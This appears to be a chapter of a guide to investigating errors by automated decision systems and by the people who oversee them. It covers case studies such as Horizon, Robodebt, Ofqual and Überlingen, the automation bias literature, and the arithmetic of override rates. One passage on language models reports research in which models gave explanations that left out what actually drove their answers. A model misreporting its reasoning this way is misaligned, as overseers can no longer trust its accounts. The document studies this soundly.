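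The public inquiry, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted on Horizon evidence and that some 10,000 were eligible for redress, and it heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. It found that the Post Office had maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024, and the people it cleared could choose a fixed payment of £600,000. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion across all the schemes. Some shortfalls came from mistakes by branch staff and others could have been theft, so each one needed its own check against a record that Horizon had not produced.

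Repairs can introduce errors too. The Targeted Compliance Framework had five known software errors apart from the missing discretion. Two of them kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, affecting 1,165 job seekers. DEWR's technical staff found the first in April 2020, but the department did not release repairs until August and September 2023. Those repairs caused another error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. A developer can catch such errors by keeping a file of old cases with known correct answers and replaying all of them after every change, not only the ones the change was meant to fix.

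For complicated rules, a second team can write its own program and run both programs on thousands of cases. Every disagreement points to a mistake in at least one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because separate teams can make the same mistake. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. People tend to misread the same difficult passages, so the second team should work from the statute and not from the first team's design.

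### Predicting the wrong thing

Software can also accurately predict something other than what the organisation needs to know. In the standard example, from the 2010s, US hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the theory that the sickest patients cost the most.

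Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the software at one large hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Among patients with the same score, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. At any given level of illness, the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care. Their predicted costs were lower as a result, so they had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected automatically. Selecting patients by illness would have raised that share to 46.5%.

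Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing the health of the two groups, because health was what the programme was meant to improve. Checking the software's predictions against later bills would have revealed no fault, since it predicted costs well for both groups. Deleting race from the data would not have helped either, because the software never used it. To make the same kind of comparison, an investigator can ask exactly what the model predicts, write down next to it what the organisation wants, and measure what the organisation wants independently for people with equal scores.

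The developer confirmed the result on national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, within days of publication. A 2024 federal rule gave health providers until May 2025 to look for decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Providers could miss software like this, because race was not among its inputs.

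### A school's past and a student's grade

In 2020 the government cancelled England's school exams because of COVID-19, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce A-level grades without them. Universities use these grades to admit students. Teachers sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the class. For larger classes, Ofqual's software used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It took the school's grades in the subject from the previous three years, adjusted them for the current students' results in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

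Suppose a school's adjusted grade distribution is 10% A, 30% B, 40% C and 20% D. In a class of 20, the top two students get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. If the class has three outstanding students, the third gets a B. The teacher can rank her third but has no way to tell the software that she is far ahead of the fourth student.

Ofqual wanted grades to keep the same value nationally from one year to the next, and the software achieved this. But it lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had submitted. The smallest classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little past data to use, and this favoured private schools, which have more small classes. After four days of protest, the government let every student have the teacher's grade if it was higher. The share of A and A* grades then rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, which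 suggests that many teachers had been generous.

Nobody can say what a student would have scored in an exam that never took place. An investigator can still test a complaint of unfair treatment by changing only the student's school and keeping everything else about her the same, including her rank. If her grade moves from B to A, the software has marked her down because of the results of earlier students at her school.

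Ofqual had tried its method on the 2019 exams, for which the real grades were known. But teachers had not ranked their students that year, so Ofqual used the order of the students' actual exam marks, which gave the test better rankings than the software would have in 2020. When an organisation reports a system's accuracy in trials, the investigator should check that the trials used the kind of information the system has in real use.

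### Rare conditions and false alarms

Some tools are accurate by the usual measures, yet most of their flags are wrong. Suppose software screens 10,000 benefit claims for fraud, and 1% are fraudulent. It catches 95% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the honest ones (its specificity).

- Of the 100 fraudulent claims, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 honest claims, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495.
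- It flags 590 claims in all, and 95 ÷ 590 is about 16%.

About 84% of the people the machine flags are honest. Its error rate is 5% for both honest and dishonest people, but there are 99 times as many honest people. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would only increase the share of correct flags from 16% to 17% (100 of 595). Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the false alarms from 495 to 99, and nearly half of all flags would be correct.

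Whether these flags are machine errors depends on what the organisation does with them. The 590 flags are useful as a list of claims to review, because a flagged claim is 16 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. But if the software stops payment on all of them, it makes 495 inadequate decisions. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to about 78%, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first; running the same software again would repeat all 495 mistakes.

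Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, made by the medical records company Epic, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 7% of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model identified a third of these cases, and only 12% of its warnings were correct. The rarity of sepsis explains part of that low figure, but at the same 7% rate, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have been correct in about 59% of its warnings, so most of the shortfall came from the model's own weakness.

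An investigator who hears that a tool is "95% accurate" should ask how common the condition is among the people it screens, then check a random sample of flagged cases to see how many were flagged correctly. The investigator should also check a sample of cleared cases, because missed cases usually don't lead to complaints the way false alarms do.

### Language models that change their answers

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to identical facts. An official who submits the same file twice may get an approval and then a refusal. This can happen because a model writes its answer in small pieces of text, computing the probabilities of the possible next pieces and normally picking one partly at random.

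Developers can turn off the random choice so that the model always takes the likeliest continuation, but the same request can still produce different answers. The computers that run a model handle many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which they add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two continuations are almost equally likely, that may be enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same request 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

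An investigator has to repeat the run many times to find this fault. If a model refuses an eligible applicant in 10% of runs, a single replay has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Thirty replays have about a 96% chance of producing at least one refusal, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. A model that approves an applicant in 21 of 30 runs and refuses her in the other nine has also failed to treat her consistently, which is part of treating her fairly.

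Stable answers can still be wrong or depend on something irrelevant. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate.

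Wording and order can also change a machine's decision. In *The Medium is the Message*, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Models became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates. They chose the candidate listed first in the prompt about 63% of the time. A recruiter can check for this in seconds by swapping the order of two CVs. If the software changes its choice, its ranking of those two candidates means little.

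Language models also get plain facts wrong. In 2025 the US news organisation ProPublica examined a tool that a government employee had built to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It gave the model only the opening pages of each document. The contracts were accurate and complete, so this was a machine error, and anyone who checked a few values against the contracts would have found it.

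Asking the model why it decided as it did is no substitute for these tests, because its explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what caused the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers by making "A" the correct option in every example in the prompt, and the models produced justifications that left out the pattern. The studies from 2025 tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their percentages are weak evidence about a system in use today. However, an investigator can run the same tests on the exact model, instructions and settings that produced the decision.

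### Searching for the other cases

Software applies the same instructions to every file, so a fault that depends on certain conditions returns whenever those conditions do, whereas a tired official who misreads one file may read the next correctly. The royal commission described Robodebt's automation as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt therefore applied one mistaken division to 433,000 people. For the same reason, Waymo had to correct the software in every affected car, not only in those that had passed a school bus.

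One confirmed machine error is a reason to look for other occurrences of the same fault. After the Dalmellington transfer, Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 occurrences of the fault in 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time, one by one. Someone who had compared ten of those corrections might have spotted the common cause years earlier.

The investigator first describes the conditions that trigger the fault as narrowly as the evidence allows, for example "the same pouch barcode recorded more than once". They then search all records for those conditions to produce a list of suspect cases, including those of people who never complained. Each case still needs its own check, because some of the results may be correct. Robodebt's averaging would have given the right figure for someone with perfectly steady wages, although the method was unlawful for them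 too.

The description of the conditions may be too narrow, so the investigator should also check a random sample of cases outside the list. Finding no errors in a small sample is only mildly reassuring. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is more than 4,000 people in a scheme the size of Robodebt. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of cases checked.

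With language models, the search is harder because the conditions may be impossible to write down and the same file may fail on one run and pass on the next. Investigators can instead rerun a large random sample of files several times and have reviewers judge the files that get different answers. The reviewers also need to judge some files that get the same answer each time, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

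While it searches for the error, the organisation should stop the software from making more decisions of the suspect kind. DEWR had a draft legal opinion on its cancellations in March 2024 and let them continue until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong to the job seekers.

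## Finding the overseer's error

Once an investigator knows whether the software's output was adequate, they can tell whether the overseer wrongly accepted a bad output or wrongly overrode a good one. The investigator should treat these errors separately because fixing one can make the other worse. If a benefits office responds to a wrongful acceptance by telling its staff to trust the software less, the staff will probably catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its sound decisions.

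### Why overseers let wrong outputs stand

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that automation bias, or following a machine without enough checking, can lead to errors of omission or commission. A fraud officer makes an error of omission by overlooking a suspicious claim because the software did not flag it. The officer makes an error of commission by stopping an honest claimant's payment because the software flagged the claim, even though the file contained proof that it was sound.

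Accepting a wrong output does not prove automation bias. Suppose software decides 98 of every 100 claims correctly, and an officer working alone would get 90 right. An officer who always follows the software will do better than one who always ignores it, but will accept its two errors. To prove bias, the investigator has to show that the officer could have found the error with a check that was reasonable in that job.

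Some jobs make such a check nearly impossible. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers of industrial plants automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. If the machine uses more information than the operator can, or works faster, the operator cannot redo the work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A wrong result may look as acceptable as a right one. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when the machine fails.

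Bainbridge's argument is weaker where checking is easier than deciding. A lawyer might need a day to find the one relevant clause in a long contract, but only a minute to check a clause that software has found. The argument is also weaker where the overseer has information that the machine lacks.

Attention fades when little happens. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

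Rare errors are also hard to notice. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. As software improves and its errors become rarer, overseers may become more likely to miss each one. These were laboratory tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often overseers in a benefits office miss errors. But the result gives an investigator reason to check how long the overseer had been working and how many correct outputs they had approved since the last wrong one.

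### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the experimental evidence on wrongful acceptance comes from medicine, where researchers can plant an error in a case whose answer they know. In 2021 Maia Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation from software. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a short, simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately than with no recommendation, which suggests that an explanation can make bad advice more convincing.

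Two years later, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Dratsch's team made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to a machine, but not how often a real product misleads them.

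More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from a model's errors. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

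About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14 points. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the gap in the other three was about 28 points.

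No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway lost nothing by following a wrong suggestion. To measure the harm alone, researchers need to know what each doctor would have answered without help.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After answering a question, the doctor saw a language model's answer and the medical sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The doctors became more accurate overall. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. In nearly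 all of those 17 decisions, the doctor had judged that a source supported the model's answer.

| | Doctor judged that at least one source supported the model | Doctor judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor wrong, model right:** doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **Doctor right, model wrong:** doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

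The doctors usually rejected wrong advice when they found no support for it, so they were not following the model blindly. They were much more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, when it seemed to have a source. However, this part of the study was not randomised, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in the source. The 35% is also based on only 23 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

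In a similar case, an investigator should open the source that the overseer saw. If the source seems to support the wrong answer even when read carefully, the overseer had some reason to accept the output. If it plainly supports a different answer, the overseer misread it or did not read it.

The other information on the screen also matters. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice in that case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Since the display affected how well doctors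 with similar training performed, an investigator should examine it before blaming the doctor.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial of a language model called AMIE, had more reassuring results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses, and the researchers concluded that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, whereas the errors in the ChatGPT trials were deliberately subtle. The 6.5% also leaves out any hallucinations that none of the cardiologists noticed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. This may explain much of the difference between these trials.

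### Why overseers overturn right outputs

Some overseers reject sound outputs because a machine produced them, which is called algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

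Whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is stronger may depend on the task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. Every prediction method makes visible mistakes, which give its users repeated reasons to lose faith in it.

An overseer may also reject an output out of overconfidence, as when an interviewer believes they can read people better than a test can. Or the overseer may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the software lacked. A recruiter who hires a low-scoring applicant might have seen her do excellent work in a previous job, or might just have enjoyed talking to her. The personnel file may look the same in both cases, so researchers have compared many overrides to see which explanation is more common.

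### Judges and hiring managers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Software scored those risks from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

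The researchers could not count the judges' mistakes directly, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned similar defendants to different judges almost at random, and some judges released people whom others would have detained, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 such cases, the judge has chosen less accurately than the software. The judge's leniency cannot explain the difference, because both groups contain 80 people.

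On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase over the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. These findings depend on the estimates for detained defendants, but several methods and several definitions of misconduct gave similar results.

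The more accurate judges did not override the software less often, and they overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper to those the other judges chose. They seem to have made better use of private information. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors like race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and the reasons for the overrides are more informative.

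Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among 445 managers at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers could ignore the ratings, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The researchers measured success mainly by how long new workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms had to pay to train each new one.

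Introducing the test lengthened workers' stays by about a quarter. But the managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, workers' stays were 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week for the median worker. The researchers compared managers at the same location and accounted for their applicants' ratings, so a shortage of good applicants is unlikely to explain the difference.

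Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour, they found no sign that managers were choosing people who would work harder before they left. Green applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Some apparent exceptions may still have been sensible. The data did not show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant may have done so after every green one had declined. The researchers also warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled or complex jobs.

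These averages cannot show whether a particular override was wrong, because even a judge or manager with a poor record may have had a good reason for it. The investigator should ask what information led the overseer to override the software, then check whether it was true, relevant and not already included in the software's calculation. For example, if a risk score already includes earlier arrests, a judge who detains someone for having many of them has counted them twice.

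### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

Overseers can also override a sound output because someone else tells them to. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flown by Russia's Bashkirian Airlines collided with a DHL cargo Boeing near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard both aircraft. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in 2004. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that directs one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late, and his instruction reached the Tupolev seconds before the TCAS instruction.

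| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. This was a wrongful override because the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

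The Tupolev's crew had to choose within seconds between TCAS and a controller, who normally had authority over their course. Their operations manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and called TCAS an additional aid. The international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the crew rejected the TCAS instruction because it came from a machine.

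The controller could not see what TCAS had told either crew. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, as managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning on his radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. The investigators named the crew's continued descent and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes of the collision, and the rules for TCAS and the night staffing as systemic causes.

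### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

Overseers sometimes catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers answer a child-welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. From 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The county later found that the software had sometimes miscounted families' records, often by returning a zero where the records showed something else. Strictly, this was an error in reading the input, but it still tested the overseers because the workers could open the correct records themselves.

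Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a report in the highest risk category. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, workers investigated 66% of the reports that the software put in this category, but only 57% of those it put there by mistake. The 66% includes the misplaced reports, so workers must have investigated more than 66% of the reports that belonged there.

The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Later events suggest they were usually right to do so. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the other families in that range.

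The workers had information that the software's mistake did not affect. They had heard the call and could look up a family's history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. The researchers suspect that all of this helped, but they studied past decisions and could not test each factor separately. They also cannot say whether the software should have explained its scores. Workers might have spotted a false zero in an explanation, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the records.

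Professionals in a European experiment did not distinguish good advice from bad in this way. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with advice from software. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow one system as the other, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

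The two findings are compatible. A call worker can compare a low score with an alarming phone call, but a recruiter may have no fact to compare with a discriminatory recommendation. Rejecting one woman may look reasonable, but the discrimination may become visible only when someone compares the recommendations for many women and men. An organisation should not expect its overseers to find such a pattern if it shows them one case at a time.

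### The cost of disagreeing

An overseer who suspects an error may still let the output stand because disagreeing is risky or takes too long. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Staff described having too little time to consider each profile and fearing trouble with their managers if they changed one, so the low rate of changes is poor evidence that the profiles were correct.

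The EDPS describes a similar fear among overseers generally. An overseer who overrides the machine may have to answer for it if the machine was right, but one who accepts a wrong output can at least point to the machine's recommendation.

Such consequences can influence even judges, who have far more independence than job centre staff. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

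Public scrutiny can also make judges follow the software more without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon after, and misconduct rates changed little.

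### Four questions for a single case

An investigator can distinguish an overseer's personal error from a task that made failure likely by asking what the overseer saw, how long they had to look at it, what power they had, and what consequences they faced for disagreeing. The answers should come from logs and documents as well as interviews, because people who know how a case ended may remember it differently.

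| Question | Evidence | Suggests a personal error | Suggests a task set up to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the overseer see? | A copy of the screen, and a list of the records they could open | The screen showed the fact that contradicted the output | The fact was in a system they could not open |
| For how long? | Time stamps, and the number of cases that day | They had 20 minutes and used ten seconds | Their quota allowed only ten seconds |
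| With what power? | Software permissions, written rules and past overrides | They could change the output themselves | They could only recommend a change, and managers ignored such recommendations |
| At what cost? | Targets, appraisals, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed | Agreeing and disagreeing took equal effort | Each override needed a written defence and counted against them |

Suppose a benefits officer approves the software's refusal of a claim although the claimant's payslips prove that she is eligible. The payslips were one click away, the officer had half an hour, and colleagues regularly overturned refusals without trouble. Unless something else, such as illness, explains the lapse, the officer made a personal error. Now suppose another officer approves the same refusal but has to finish 240 cases in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If opening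 and reading the payslips takes five minutes, the officer cannot check every claim and meet the target. The managers who set the target are then mainly responsible for the wrongly approved refusal.

The same questions work for overrides. A judge makes a personal error if they have the full report, enough time and complete freedom to decide, but detain a low-risk defendant because of a crime someone else committed. The Tupolev's crew had the power to follow TCAS, but they had only seconds to decide, and their manual pointed them towards the controller. Their case shows that a personal error and a badly designed task can occur together. When they do, the findings should record both.

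When the answers are mixed, the investigator can give the same case to several of the overseer's colleagues, with the same screen and time limit and without telling them how it ended. Safety investigators call this the substitution test. If one colleague in ten accepts the wrong output, the overseer probably made an avoidable mistake, but if eight in ten accept it, replacing the overseer would achieve little. Colleagues who know they are being tested will probably take more care than usual, so a high failure rate is strong evidence that the task is at fault, while a low one is weaker evidence that the overseer is.

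Sometimes the evidence is missing, as it still is for what the Waymo agent could see when they answered "No" about the school bus. If an organisation kept no copy of the screen and no time stamps, it cannot show that its overseer had a fair chance to get the decision right. The investigator can still report that the decision was wrong, but should not call it a personal error without that evidence.

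## Measuring whether the overseer makes decisions better

To find out whether its overseers reduce mistakes overall, an organisation has to compare the number of machine errors they fix with the number of correct outputs they wrongly override. Investigating one case can reveal an overseer's mistake, but it can't show whether the organisation would make fewer mistakes without overseers.

### When oversight lowers the error rate

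Suppose software approves or refuses benefit claims, and a caseworker reviews each decision before it takes effect. Three rates determine how many final decisions are wrong:

- The **machine error rate**, *e*, is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong.
- The **correction rate**, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the caseworker puts right.
- The **wrongful override rate**, *o*, is the share of the right outputs that the caseworker overturns.

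A final decision is wrong if the software was wrong and the caseworker let the output stand, which happens in *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. It is also wrong if the software was right and the caseworker overturned it, which happens in (1 − *e*)*o* of all cases. Therefore:

Final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Without the caseworker, the error rate would be *e*. Oversight lowers it only if corrections outnumber wrongful overrides, that is, if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*.

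If software decides 10,000 claims with a 5% error rate, it gets 500 wrong and 9,500 right. A caseworker who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 200. If the same caseworker wrongly overturns 3% of the right outputs, that adds 285 errors. The total is then 585, so the final error rate is 5.85%, worse than with no overseer. If the caseworker wrongly overturns only 1%, or 95 claims, the final error rate falls to 3.95%. The break-even point is 200 wrongful overrides, or about 2.1% of the right outputs.

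The break-even rate of wrongful overrides falls as the software improves. Suppose a new version makes errors in only 1% of claims and the caseworker still corrects 40% of them. That is 40 corrections in 10,000 claims. Forty wrongful overrides among the 9,900 right outputs would cancel them out, so the break-even rate is about 0.4%. A caseworker who wrongly overturns 1% of right outputs lowered the error rate from 5% to 3.95% with the old version, but would raise it from 1% to 1.59% with the new one. An organisation that found its oversight useful two years ago therefore needs to measure it again after a major software update, even if the same people are doing the same job.

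### When one error does more harm than the other

The formula treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful. If machine errors and wrongful overrides do different amounts of harm, oversight is worthwhile when *ec* × (the harm from one machine error) is greater than (1 − *e*)*o* × (the harm from one wrongful override).

Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the answer. Suppose caseworkers review only refusals, so a machine error means refusing someone eligible and a wrongful override means paying someone ineligible. Say a wrongful refusal does £2,000 of harm and a wrongful payment costs £500. With the first set of rates, 200 corrections prevent £400,000 of harm and 285 wrongful overrides cost £142,500. Oversight is then worth £257,500, even though it raises the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 585. If each of the 10,000 reviews costs £10 in wages, the net benefit falls to £157,500.

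Now suppose the software refuses firearms licences, and licensing an unfit applicant does ten times as much harm as refusing a fit one. Even with a wrongful override rate of 1%, which lowered the number of errors, the 95 wrongful overrides do as much harm as 950 wrongful refusals. The 200 corrections prevent far less harm than that, so the decisions would do less harm without the overseer.

Where overseers review both approvals and refusals, the organisation should measure the rates separately for each. Overturning a correct approval and overturning a correct refusal harm different people in different ways, and a combined override rate does not show which error is happening.

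### How well overseers discriminate and how readily they override

A manager who learns that caseworkers miss 60% of the software's errors may tell them to be more sceptical, which will probably increase wrongful overrides too. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they report seeing one of them.

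In this model, every output gives the overseer some degree of suspicion. Right outputs usually cause little suspicion and wrong ones cause more, but the two overlap, because some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer overrides whenever their suspicion passes a certain threshold. If both kinds of output produce bell curves of suspicion with the same spread, the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, measures how well the overseer discriminates. It is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

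d′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*o*)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives −0.25 for a correction rate of 40% and −1.88 for a wrongful override rate of 3%, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.63. An overseer who overrides at random has a d′ of zero.

Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same. With a machine error rate of 5%, the same caseworker could produce any of these results:

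| Readiness to override | Correction rate | Wrongful override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Medium | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| High | 60% | 8.4% | 10% |

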